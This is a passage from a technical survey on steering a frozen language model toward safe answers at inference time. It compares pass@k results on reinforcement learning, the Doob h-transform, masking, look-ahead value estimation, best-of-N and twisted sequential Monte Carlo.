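pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

In one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, 450 steps of training raised pass@1 on held-out problems from 10.2% to 28.3% but lowered pass@256 from 69.1% to 63.9%. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model (the model before reinforcement learning) scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. Coding and visual reasoning showed the same pattern. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes the model more likely to produce answers the base model could already produce, but narrows the range of answers it can reach. Some of the differences are small,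 though, and three of the six algorithms they compared slightly beat the base model at k = 256 on the held-out problems.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. They count a correct answer only if an 8-billion-parameter judge model also marks its reasoning as correct. On this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model outperforms its base model at every k up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem and read solutions by hand. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 of the hardest problems that the base model solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Luck probably explains part of the base models' success at large k, but given those checks, it is unlikely to explain most of it. The objection also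 matters less for refusals, because a refusal is safe whatever reasoning led to it.

Wu and colleagues compared which questions each model solved, using up to 16,384 draws on some tasks. ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with prolonged reinforcement learning, and its starting model both solved 2,388 questions. Another 48 were solved only by ProRL, and 175 only by the starting model. Some of these differences are due to chance, since a model that rarely solves a question may succeed in one set of draws and fail in the next. Training improved efficiency much more than it changed which questions the model could solve. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, first-attempt success rose from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every puzzle with 2,048 attempts.

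The clearest counterexample is in *RL Grokking Recipe* by Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025). They invented a programming language for a puzzle game, so that no model could have seen solutions in training. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each, and reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. They then rewarded programs for the fraction of test cases passed before switching back to the pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps after the switch, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%. The partial credit was essential because it gave higher rewards to failures that were closer to success. A sampler could use the same signal as a guide, but it would have to repeat the search for every request.

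Controlled experiments help explain why the results differ. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning never raised pass@128 on problems in that range, but it raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42 points when the training problems were just beyond the model's existing ability (11 to 14 operations). Skills transferred to a new kind of story problem when about 1% of the pretraining data had covered it, but not when only 0.1% had.

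Models seem to learn new combinations of old skills more easily than new skills. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model that had first learned the component skills reached 36.9% on unfamiliar combinations after reinforcement learning, compared with 10.5% for one that had trained on worked examples of combined problems. In *OMEGA* (2025), however, models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and accuracy stayed near zero when a problem needed a new strategy. In *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026), a small model was taught two ways of solving arithmetic puzzles. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to at least 95% by teaching it to choose the better method for each puzzle. Models that had learned only one method levelled off at about 50% or 60%, and no new method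 appeared.

Training on demonstrations extends what a model can reach more dependably than reinforcement learning alone. Cai and colleagues found problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, added a teacher's written solutions for about 20 of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than the base models', while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Wu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same model and dataset. On Minerva, reinforcement learning did better with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but supervised fine-tuning did better with 256 (66.9% against 55.2%). Only supervised fine-tuning beat the base model's 63.2% with 256 attempts.

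On balance, a frozen model sampled with a large budget and a reliable checker can reach almost everything that a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning can. It falls further short of a model whose training includes demonstrations or carefully staged rewards. This conclusion is tentative because the experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the leading laboratories train far larger ones for longer. The experiments also tested only mathematics, code and puzzles. Whether training adds new abilities matters little for refusals, since the frozen model's ability to refuse is rarely in doubt, but it matters more when safety requires expertise, as in writing secure software.

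### Which model to freeze

The starting models in this dispute have often had further training after pretraining. Yue and colleagues used raw pretrained models for mathematics but mostly fine-tuned ones for code. Sun and colleagues and Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with models already trained to follow instructions, and ProRL began with a model trained on the reasoning of a stronger one. Papers on guided sampling also use such models. Huang, Block and colleagues, for example, state that their "base policy" may already have been through supervised fine-tuning or RLHF.

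This changes what an experiment can show about replacing fine-tuning. Suppose a raw model refuses a dangerous request once in 1,000 answers, and fine-tuning raises the rate to 95%. Conditioning on safety then takes 1.05 draws on average from the fine-tuned model and 1,000 from the raw one. The first result shows that sampling can make a model safe when fine-tuning has already made it nearly safe. To show that sampling can replace safety training, an experiment should freeze a model trained to follow instructions without any examples of refusing or avoiding harm. To show that it can replace fine-tuning altogether, the experiment has to freeze a raw model.

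Fine-tuning can make the sampler's task harder. If a model has been trained to refuse 99.9% of questions about medication, it will rarely give a helpful, safe answer, and a developer who wants one may do better with an earlier version of the model. The prompt also changes the model's output distribution without changing the weights, and developers commonly give raw models a few worked examples. Yue and colleagues left these out to keep the comparison fair, and found that the base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text. Freezing a model for this purpose therefore means fixing the prompt template, the temperature and any truncation along with the weights.

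### Estimating the probability of a safe answer

With those settings fixed, a developer can estimate Z for a prompt by drawing n answers, scoring them and dividing the number of safe ones, s, by n. When safe answers are rare, the estimate's relative error is about 1/√s, so 100 safe answers give an error of about 10%, however many draws were needed.

The developer should do this separately for each prompt and average the expected numbers of draws rather than the probabilities. Suppose the probability Z is 0.9 on 99% of prompts and one in a million on the rest. Using the average probability, 0.89, gives an estimate of 1.1 draws per request. The true average is about 10,000 draws, nearly all of them from the remaining 1% of prompts.

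If no safe answer appears, the count gives only an upper limit. When the true probability is Z, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − Z)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the limit that Wu and colleagues use:

Z ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After 8,192 failures, the upper limit on the chance of success per draw is 0.037%. The true value could be one in 10,000 or one in a trillion, so the developer has no evidence that any practical number of draws will succeed. A developer who tests 1,000 prompts and wants all the limits to hold simultaneously with 95% confidence needs a limit of about 10/n for each, where n is the number of failed draws per prompt.

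Scoring errors also matter more when the success rate is very low. If the scorer wrongly passes one unsafe answer in 100,000 and only one answer in a million is safe, about 91% of the answers that pass are unsafe. When only a few answers pass, someone should read them.

A lower limit on Z requires a different method and access to the model's token probabilities. The developer writes a safe answer, such as a one-sentence refusal, and multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to each token in it. Z can't be smaller than this product, or than the sum of the products for several different refusals. The individual probabilities also show which tokens make a refusal unlikely. If the first token has probability 0.00001 and the remaining tokens have a joint probability of 0.1, the refusal has a probability of one in a million, mostly because of the first token.

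This limit is too weak to help for long answers. Wu and colleagues measured how well a base model predicted another model's reasoning on competition problems that the base model could solve. On one set, the typical probability per token was about 0.81, which gives a single 1,000-token text a probability of about 10^−93. The base model could still solve the problems because a huge number of different texts, too many to list, lead to the right answer.

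Some prompts will therefore remain undecided, with a tiny lower limit and an upper limit that depends only on how long the developer sampled. For these prompts, the developer can set a maximum number of draws and return a fixed refusal after reaching it. This keeps the answer safe, but the refusal then comes from the program rather than from the target distribution.

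## Estimating from a partial answer whether it will end safely

Steering token by token can avoid most of the computation that rejection sampling requires, but it needs the look-ahead function h(s). For a safe/unsafe condition, h(s) is the probability that the frozen model ends safely when continuing from the partial answer s. For a graded tilt, h(s) is the average final tilt when the frozen model finishes s without steering.

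### The Doob h-transform

The target probability of a partial answer is the total target probability of all complete answers that begin with it. Each of those has probability p(y) × tilt(y) / Z, and p(y) splits into the probability of s and the probability of the rest given s. Adding them up gives

t(s) = p(s) h(s) / Z

Dividing t(s + v) by t(s), where v is a possible next token, extends the previous section's next-token formula to any non-negative tilt:

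t(v | s) = p(v | s) × h(s + v) / h(s)

This formula is called the Doob h-transform. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove it for text that must follow a formal grammar, such as computer code. A sampler that applies the formula at every token gives each answer exactly its target probability and never has to discard a draw.

The function also obeys a backward recursion. For a complete answer, h is the tilt itself. For a partial answer,

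h(s) = sum over v of p(v | s) × h(s + v)

so each value is an average of the values one token later.

Suppose a user makes a harmful request. The frozen model begins with "Sure" 90% of the time, and those answers end safely 1% of the time. It begins with "Sorry" 10% of the time, and those answers end safely 90% of the time. Before the first word, the probability h that the answer will end safely is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.099. The model conditioned on a safe ending therefore begins with "Sorry" with probability 0.09 / 0.099, or about 91%.

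The correction continues after the first word. Suppose "Sorry" is followed by "I can't" 85% of the time and by "for the delay" 15% of the time. If the first continuation always ends safely and the second does so a third of the time, the overall chance of a safe ending is the 90% above. Conditioning on a safe ending then raises the probability of "I can't" from 85% to 94%.

### Masking is not conditioning

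A common shortcut, called masking, is to block only the tokens that would make an acceptable answer impossible and renormalise the rest. Developers use it to make models produce valid code or database queries. In the example, both openings can still lead to a safe answer, so masking blocks neither and "Sure" stays at 90%.

Alpay and Senturk give a similar example with two letters. The frozen model starts with "a" 60% of the time and "b" 40% of the time. It goes on to complete a valid string in 10% of cases after "a" and 1% after "b". Masking leaves the probability of "b" at 40%, while conditioning lowers it to 6.25%. They prove that the two methods agree at a given step only when h is the same for every permitted token. They also prove that the KL divergence between the two methods at that step is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the largest h to the smallest. For "Sure" and "Sorry"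 that ratio is 90, so the bound is 4.5 nats, and the actual divergence is 1.84 nats.

With a perfect checker, masking guarantees that every finished answer is acceptable, but it produces acceptable answers in the wrong proportions. Nine in ten begin with "Sure", and the mask has to divert almost all of these, since only 1% of them would have ended safely on their own. The mask acts only at the last token where a safe ending is still possible, so an answer may go a long way towards complying before the mask diverts it. If the checker is slightly too lenient, these are probably the answers it will wrongly pass.

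Masking works best for constraints that a program can check word by word. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, call these "prefix-checkable" and contrast them with topic and formality. Their example is poetic metre, because a program can refuse any word that breaks it. A list of banned words is also prefix-checkable, but most safety constraints depend on the content of the whole answer.

### One function with several names

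Researchers in different fields call h by different names. In sequential Monte Carlo, which grows many partial answers in parallel, it is called the optimal twist function. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the expected final tilt, up to a constant for each length that cancels when the sampler renormalises.

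Reinforcement learning researchers work with its logarithm. For a tilt of exp(r(y)/beta), they define the soft value as V(s) = beta log h(s), so h is the exponentiated soft value. The backward recursion then becomes

V(s) = beta log( sum over v of p(v | s) exp(V(s + v)/beta) )

which they call the soft Bellman equation. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, prove the same equivalence for models that do not write from left to right.

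*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) trains a prefix scorer to predict the average final reward, and its sampler exponentiates that prediction. The exact correction instead needs h, the average of the exponentiated reward. With beta = 1, an opening that leads to a reward of 0 or −10 with equal chance has an average reward of −5, which exponentiates to 0.007, but its h is 0.5. Another opening always leads to a reward of −2, so both methods give it 0.135. The average-reward rule therefore favours the second opening by a factor of 20, while the exact rule favours the first by a factor of 3.7.

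The rules differ because the exact one accounts for later steering. After the first opening, the sampler can still avoid the bad ending, but the average reward is calculated as if the frozen model will write the rest unaided. The two rules nearly agree when the ending is almost certain or when beta is large. Mudgal and colleagues show that their rule is optimal for an objective that applies token by token, and acknowledge that this objective is more restrictive than the one for whole answers. If a prefix scorer predicts the average tilt and the sampler multiplies by that prediction directly, the scorer is the same function as h.

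### Why h has to be estimated

The definition of h involves every way of finishing an answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 500 tokens still to write, there are 10^2500 continuations. The recursion doesn't help, because it requires the values for all longer texts first. Botta and colleagues' knapsack example showed that no general shortcut exists unless P = NP.

Nitanda, Bu and colleagues (2026) note in *Slowly Annealed Langevin Dynamics* that h can be estimated by sampling continuations during generation or by training a model of it beforehand. Sampling is simple but takes a lot of computation. Estimating a 1% chance of a safe ending to within a tenth of its value takes about 10,000 completions, and this has to be repeated for each candidate token at each step. By contrast, rejection sampling would find a safe answer in the "Sure" and "Sorry" example after about ten draws. Estimating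 h by sampling afresh for every request is therefore rarely sensible. Training a network spreads the computation over many requests, because what the network learns from one prompt can help it estimate h for another.

### Learning from finished answers

The most direct method is classification. A developer has the frozen model write many answers, labels each one safe (a = 1) or unsafe (a = 0), and gives every prefix of an answer the label of the whole. A network then learns to predict that label by minimising, over all prefixes,

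−a log h(s) − (1 − a) log(1 − h(s))

The best prediction for a prefix is h, the share of its continuations that end safely. Yang and Klein call their version of this method FUDGE (Future Discriminators for Generation). They stress that the classifier predicts whether the text *will* have a property, not whether it already does.

In one experiment, GPT-2 Medium completed rhyming couplets from the first lines of the closing couplets in Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. Separate predictors for metre, rhyme and the end of the sentence were trained on text sampled from 10 million generations, and their log-probabilities were added to the model's. This assumes that the three properties are independent given the text so far. The completions met all three requirements 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and 0% for the frozen model without the predictors. They scored 0.44 on an automatic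 measure of grammar, the same as the fine-tuned model's completions, while the frozen model alone scored 0.52.

The classifier needs to be trained on answers that the frozen model finished. If people wrote the labelled answers, the classifier learns how often people who begin with a given prefix end safely, which may be far from the frozen model's rate. The prefixes can come from anywhere, as the form of the loss in Zhao and colleagues shows. This is useful when the model seldom refuses, because a developer can supply the word "Sorry" and let the model continue instead of waiting for it to begin that way.

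Classification typically fails when safe endings are rare. Suppose the true chance h of a safe ending is one in 100,000 and the network predicts one in 1,000. The prediction is 100 times too high, but the error adds less than 0.001 nats to the loss. Because the Doob formula depends on ratios of h, the full factor of 100 carries over to the sampler.

Balancing the data so that half the labels are safe gives the network more to learn from, and Yang and Klein expect it would have helped in their couplet task. But it distorts the predicted probabilities. In the "Sure" and "Sorry" example, balancing would raise the predictions to about 8% and 99%, so the sampler would choose "Sorry" only 57% of the time instead of 91%. The developer has to convert the predictions back to the original odds before using them.

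To save computation, FUDGE also considers only the 200 tokens that the frozen model rates most likely at each step. Like top-p truncation, this can remove every refusal. Yang and Klein say the method can't guarantee the desired property, because of this truncation and because the classifier is only approximate.

Squared-error regression extends the idea to graded scores. Mudgal and colleagues train their prefix scorer to minimise

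(V(s) − r(y))² / 2

over every prefix s of an answer y that the frozen model wrote. Although each answer supplies only one noisy outcome, they prove that under regularity conditions training converges to a stationary point of the loss with the true expected reward in place of r(y). Replacing the reward with the tilt makes h the best prediction.

This replacement causes the method's main difficulty. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a beta of 0.1, the tilt ranges from 1 to about 22,000. A few high-scoring answers then dominate the squared error, and the estimate for a prefix is noisy because it depends heavily on whether the sample included one of them. Regressing on the reward gives a more stable estimate, but of the wrong quantity, because it averages before exponentiating.

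### Learning from the next token, or by contrast

Soft Q-learning trains the network to satisfy the backward recursion. For each partial answer, the loss is

( log h(s) − log( sum over v of p(v | s) h(s + v) ) )²

Training treats the sum as a fixed target and adjusts only h(s). At the end of an answer, the target is the log of the tilt. The partial answers can come from any source, including stored text, but the method needs the frozen model's full next-token probabilities. Mudgal and colleagues propose CD-Q, a similar method for average reward that uses the recursion without logarithms.

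The network learns from its own predictions one token later, so reliable information enters only at the end of each answer and spreads backward from there. An error in a value near the end can therefore distort earlier values. The plain form of CD-Q has no convergence proof, though Mudgal and colleagues mention that a simple modification does. Hard constraints are also a problem because the log of a zero tilt is minus infinity, so the developer has to replace the zero with a small positive number or use a classifier's probability of safety.

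Contrastive twist learning, which Zhao and colleagues introduced, compares distributions of partial answers. For each length, it minimises the KL divergence from the target's partial answers to those that the current h implies. The gradient of this loss is

(average of the gradient of log h(s) under the current approximation) − (average of the gradient of log h(s) under the target)

Training therefore raises h on partial answers from the target and lowers it on those the current approximation produces too often. Zhao and colleagues chose this direction of the KL divergence because it penalises missing any part of the target. They hope this will keep early errors from ruling out partial answers that would have ended well.

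The method needs examples from the target, which is what the developer is trying to obtain. If the frozen model's answers are safe reasonably often, rejection sampling can supply them. Otherwise, the developer has to reweight imperfect samples by their final tilt, and if none of them is safe, the method has nothing to learn from. Zhao and colleagues tested a case where getting one exact sample could take hundreds of thousands of draws, and training on reweighted samples still produced a sampler close to the target.

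They also compared several methods on small models. In each test, they sampled one token at a time using the learned function and estimated KL(q ‖ t), where q is the sampler's distribution and t is the target. The first task was to write toxic stories with TinyStories, a 33-million-parameter model. The mathematics is the same as for safe stories, with the classifier's preference reversed. The second was to write one-star reviews with GPT-2 Medium, and the third was to write 15 tokens that lead into 10 given ones. SIXO, one of the methods, trains a classifier to tell whether a partial answer came from the target or from the frozen model.

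| Learning method (KL in nats, lower is better) | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Leading into given text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 1.11 | 0.55 | 23.9 |
| Soft Q-learning | 1.52 | 0.94 | 31.4 |
| SIXO | 1.71 | 0.73 | 20.3 |
| Classification (FUDGE) | 3.24 | 1.01 | 60.9 |

Classification did worst on all three tasks by this measure, though on the reviews soft Q-learning was slightly worse with the KL divergence reversed. Contrastive learning did best on two tasks, and SIXO did better on the third, where exact examples from the target were available for training. These models are tiny by current standards and the texts are short, so the ranking may not hold for a large chat model. The results do suggest that the choice of loss matters, even though an ideal network with unlimited data would learn the same function (up to a constant) with any of these losses.

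### Why an ordinary reward model misjudges partial answers

It is tempting to skip this training and apply an existing reward model to unfinished text. The sampler then picks the next token with probability proportional to

p(v | s) × exp(w r(s + v))

where w sets the strength of the steering. Chittepu and colleagues still give this as the general form of token-level steering in 2026, and note that methods differ mainly in how they obtain the score.

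If r comes from a reward model trained only on complete answers, its training doesn't determine how it scores partial ones. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that such a model can fit its training data perfectly while giving partial answers any scores. In their example, the model gives every partial answer a score of 0 and every complete answer its correct score, so steering with it would change nothing until the last token.

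Real networks are unlikely to be that extreme, because similar texts tend to get similar scores. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) offers some evidence from 50 prompts, using a standard reward model and answers from Llama 3.1 8B divided into four blocks. The correlation between partial and final scores rose steadily from block to block, so partial scores do carry information. But they carry the least at the beginning, where the choice between "Sure" and "Sorry" matters most. A high correlation also shows only that the scores rise and fall together, whereas the Doob formula needs the right ratios.

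Even a sensible reward model may misguide the sampler if it rates only the text so far. "Sure, here is" contains nothing harmful, so such a model is unlikely to give it a low score. The sampler needs an estimate of whether the text is likely to lead to a harmful answer.

Rashid and colleagues propose training the reward model on partial answers. If people preferred one complete answer to another, the first part of the preferred answer counts as better than the first part of the other. With unlimited data, the difference between two scores determines the probability that one partial answer belongs to the preferred answer. In their experiments, this worked better than an ordinary reward model or controlled decoding. It still doesn't produce h, because the scores depend on who wrote the answers in the preference data. They also prove that the resulting next-token probabilities come from a ratio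 of two different RLHF optima, one for each length. The two optima would be consistent with each other if the exponentiated scores satisfied the backward recursion, but the training doesn't enforce this.

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes scoring a partial answer by its best possible completion. This score is the limit of the soft value as beta approaches zero, and it suits a search for the single highest-scoring answer. For a safe/unsafe condition, however, "Sure" and "Sorry" both get the top score, because each has at least one safe continuation. "Sure" therefore stays at 90%, the same result as masking.

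### Guidance in diffusion models

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, use the same correction in a different form. They start from random noise and remove it over many small steps, so a partly denoised image corresponds to a partial answer. At each step, the model estimates the gradient of the log-probability density of images at that noise level. Researchers call this gradient the score, but it is unrelated to the output of a safety scorer.

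If h(x) is the expected final tilt given a noisy image x, the target density at that noise level is p(x) h(x) / Z, just as for partial answers. Taking logarithms and then gradients removes Z and leaves

gradient of log t(x) = gradient of log p(x) + gradient of log h(x)

The score of the target is therefore the model's own score plus a guidance term. *Inference-Time Alignment for Diffusion Models via Variationally Stable Doob's Matching* (Chang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) derives the full sampling process from this. Classifier guidance, a method from 2021, estimates h with a classifier trained on noisy images and adjusts the image along the gradient of the classifier's log-probability. It resembles FUDGE, but works with noisy images instead of unfinished sentences.

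An accurate h can still have a badly wrong gradient. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with the function sin(nx)/n. As n grows, the function approaches zero everywhere, but its slope keeps swinging between −1 and 1. A network with errors like this could pass any test of its predictions and still steer the image in random directions. They therefore add a penalty on the squared gradient of h to the squared-error loss. The penalty introduces a small bias, which vanishes as the penalty's weight approaches zero, and lets them prove that both h and its gradient converge to the right values.

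Nitanda and colleagues choose a guidance function in advance instead of learning h, and slow down the sampling to compensate. Their error bound depends partly on how much that function differs from the exact one.

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. Tokens are discrete, so they can't be changed by small amounts and there is no gradient to follow. The sampler instead uses the ratio of h-values before and after each step. (In the image case, this ratio becomes the gradient when the steps are very small.) Wang and colleagues add that a reward often exists only for the finished text, or comes from a system whose gradients nobody can access, which also rules out gradient-based guidance.

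One method trains a network to adjust the language model's token scores at each step. In each round, the current sampler produces a batch of texts, the program gives more weight to those closer to the target, and the network trains on the weighted batch. A limit on the KL divergence per round prevents a few lucky texts from dominating. With rewards for fluency and grammar, the method lowered perplexity (a measure of how unnatural a text looks to another language model) from 104 to 30, but the texts became somewhat less varied. A particle method without a learned look-ahead function reached a perplexity of 37 with the same number of samples.

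A diffusion language model must also decide which blank to fill next. *DPRM* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the h-transform to that choice. It sorts decisions into a small table by how much of the text is complete and how confident the model is, and estimates h as the average exponentiated reward in each group. On a set of school mathematics problems, this improved results by 14.6% over filling in the most confident position first. But Bu, Huang and colleagues point out that changing the order alone generally doesn't produce the full target distribution if the model still samples tokens in its usual way. For safety, a sampler therefore has to correct the model's choice of words as well as the order in which it fills them in.

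### A second network to train

All these methods require training a second model, except for sampling continuations on the spot and guidance rules chosen in advance. The frozen model's weights stay the same, but a developer still has to collect data, train the second model and check that it works. The second model can be as large as the first. Mudgal and colleagues made their prefix scorer by fine-tuning PaLM 2-XXS, the same model they were steering. Yang and Klein used much smaller networks.

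This training also brings back fine-tuning's weakness on prompts outside the training set, so the look-ahead network may also fail on an attacker's unusual prompt. Bu and colleagues found a harmless version of this problem in an image generator, where a table learned from earlier prompts failed to predict improvements on new ones.

Training a network to estimate h has two advantages over changing the model itself. The sampler can still run the safety scorer on the finished answer and reject any unsafe answer the scorer catches, even if the estimate of h was poor. The developer can also reuse the network with another frozen model. Yang and Klein note that this requires both models to divide text into the same tokens, and Mudgal and colleagues report that their prefix scorer still helped on a model it had not been trained for. However, the exact h depends on the model. If a new model ends answers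 that begin with "Sure" safely 60% of the time instead of 1%, a network trained on the old model will steer it towards unnecessary refusals.

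## Drawing the samples

A look-ahead network only supplies estimates, so the developer still needs a procedure for generating answers. The two simplest procedures don't use such estimates.

### Rejecting complete answers

For a safe/unsafe condition, rejection sampling has three steps:

1. Draw a complete answer from the frozen model.
2. Run the safety scorer on it.
3. Return the answer if the scorer labels it safe. Otherwise, discard it and go back to step 1.

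Rejection sampling needs no token probabilities, so it works even with a model that the developer can only query over the internet. If the scorer is correct, the method also samples exactly from the conditioned target. Each draw returns a particular safe answer y with probability p(y) and returns some answer with probability Z, so the returned answer is y with probability p(y)/Z.

A request takes 1/Z draws on average, but the number varies. In the "Sure" and "Sorry" example, the average is about ten, but one request in a hundred takes more than 44. If the sampler returns a fixed refusal after n rejected draws, the output distribution differs from the target by at most (1 − Z)^n in total variation.

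A graded tilt requires an upper bound M on the tilt. Step 3 then accepts an answer with probability tilt(y)/M, so each accepted answer takes M/Z draws on average. Suppose again that a prompt has three possible answers, with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 and rewards 2, 1 and 0. With beta at 1, the largest tilt is e^2, and using it as M takes 2.3 draws on average. A developer who knows only that rewards never exceed 5 has to set M to e^5, and needs about 46 draws for the same distribution. If M is too low, sampling takes fewer draws but returns the best answers too rarely.

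Rejection sampling can also start from a better proposal than the frozen model. Zhao and colleagues point out that exactness then depends on a bound on the ratio of target to proposal, and the developer would have to estimate that bound.

### Keeping the best of N

Best-of-N sampling fixes the cost in advance:

1. Draw N complete answers from the frozen model, in parallel if the hardware allows.
2. Score each one.
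3. Return the answer with the highest score.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the distribution that results. Let F(y) be the chance that a random answer from the frozen model scores no higher than y, and G(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers tie,

q(y) = F(y)^N − G(y)^N

Best-of-N does not sample from the tilted target. With N = 4, it returns the helpful answer with probability 0.76, the refusal with 0.18 and the harmful answer with 0.06. Relative to the frozen model, one unit of reward multiplies the odds by 7.1 between the harmful answer and the refusal, but by only 2.9 between the refusal and the helpful answer. An exponential tilt would use the same factor both times, so no value of beta reproduces this result. Best-of-N also uses only the ranking of the answers, so raising the top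 reward from 2 to 200 would not affect its probabilities, though it would change the tilted target drastically.

The distance from the frozen model is limited:

KL(q ‖ p) ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

At N = 16 the limit is about 1.84 nats. Many papers had quoted this expression as the exact value, but Beirami and colleagues disprove that with an example in which a model has two equally likely answers. The true divergence in that example never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the expression grows without bound as N increases. The expression is accurate when every answer is so improbable that N draws rarely contain a repeat. A chat model that often gives the same stock refusal doesn't meet that condition.

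The divergence in the other direction can be much larger, because best-of-N almost never returns the lowest-ranked answers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds it by N − 1 − log N, which is 12.2 nats at N = 16. Neither bound measures the distance to the target. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) illustrates that distance with a three-answer example in which best-of-N stays far from the optimal trade-off between reward and KL divergence until N reaches about 50.

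With a safe/unsafe scorer and ties broken at random, best-of-N amounts to rejection sampling with a limit of N draws. If at least one draw is safe, the returned answer follows the conditioned target distribution. In the "Sure" and "Sorry" example, 16 draws contain no safe answer 19% of the time, and the program then returns an unsafe answer unless it checks the winner.

Extra draws also bring diminishing returns, as *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes. Beirami and colleagues prove that the answer chosen from N draws beats a fresh answer from the frozen model at most N/(N + 1) of the time, so doubling N from 16 to 32 raises this maximum only from 94% to 97%.

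A small change brings the method back to the tilted target. Soft best-of-N picks one of the N answers at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r(y)/beta), instead of always taking the top one. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that

KL(t ‖ q) ≤ sinh(1/(2 beta))^2 / N

Twenty-eight draws guarantee a divergence below 0.01 nats when beta is 1. When beta is 0.1, the same guarantee takes about 550,000 draws, because a few rare answers can then carry most of the target's probability. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) describes another variant, best-of-Poisson, which picks the number of draws at random and comes close to the tilted target when rewards are uniformly distributed.

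All these methods choose among whole answers, so they discard the good parts of poor answers. Suppose an answer has 100 parts, each independently good or bad with equal probability, and its reward is the share of good parts. The best of 16 whole answers scores about 0.59 on average. Choosing the better of two candidates for each part scores 0.75 and uses an eighth of the tokens. Real answers don't divide neatly into independent parts, and a scorer often can't judge a part by itself, so a sampler that intervenes during writing usually needs a look-ahead function.

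### Reweighting each token

Let ĥ(s) be the estimated look-ahead value of a partial answer s. The procedure applies the Doob formula with ĥ in place of h:

1. Compute the frozen model's probability p(v | s) for each possible next token v.
2. Multiply each probability by ĥ(s + v), and divide by the sum of the products, m(s).
3. Draw a token from this guided distribution and append it.
4. Repeat until the answer ends.

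This method writes only one answer per request. Zhao and colleagues reduce the computation in step 2 by designing the network to output look-ahead values for the whole vocabulary at once.

Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of a complete answer:

q(y) = p(y) × ĥ(y)/m(start) × product of ĥ(s)/m(s) over the partial answers s along y

An exact look-ahead function satisfies the backward recursion, so every ratio ĥ(s)/m(s) is 1 and the sampling distribution reduces to the target, p(y) × tilt(y)/Z. With an imperfect ĥ, the ratios differ from 1 and distort the distribution, and the sampler never goes back to correct an earlier token. In the "Sure" and "Sorry" example, if a network estimates the chance of a safe ending after "Sure" at 5% instead of 1%, the probability of choosing "Sorry" falls from 91% to 67%.

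A sampler that works on one answer at a time can also get stuck partway through. Lipkin and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that no word may exceed five letters. A model that checks only the next token may write "fixed mortg", which obeys the rule but has no sensible continuation that does. Working on several answers at once lets the program abandon such a draft.

### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

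Sequential Monte Carlo keeps K partial answers, called particles. Zhao and colleagues' twisted version weights them with the look-ahead function and has three components.

The proposal q is the distribution from which the program draws each next token. It can be the frozen model or the guided distribution from the previous subsection. The incremental weight compares a particle's prospects before and after the new token, and corrects for the choice of proposal:

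w = p(v | s)/q(v | s) × ĥ(s + v)/ĥ(s)

Resampling replaces the particles with K random draws from the current set. The draws are with replacement, with probability proportional to weight, so a high-weight particle may appear several times and a low-weight one may be dropped.

The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Start K particles at the prompt, with ĥ set to 1 there.
2. Draw a next token for each particle from the proposal.
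3. Compute the incremental weights. At the last token, use the scorer's tilt in place of ĥ(s + v).
4. Unless the answers are complete, resample and go back to step 2.
5. Pick one finished answer at random, in proportion to the final weights.

Suppose the proposal is the frozen model and we sample four particles from the same prompt. After the first token, their estimated chances of ending safely are 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. Because they share a prompt, their weights are proportional to these values, which add up to 1.6. The first particle therefore gets 4 × 0.9/1.6 = 2.25 copies on average, the second gets 1.25, and the other two get 0.25 each.

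The actual number of copies of each particle is random. The best particle disappears 3.7% of the time, and each of the worst two disappears 77% of the time. On average, only 2.2 of the four original particles have any descendants after this step. Repeating this step over hundreds of tokens can leave all K finished answers with the same opening, which the program in effect chose early on.

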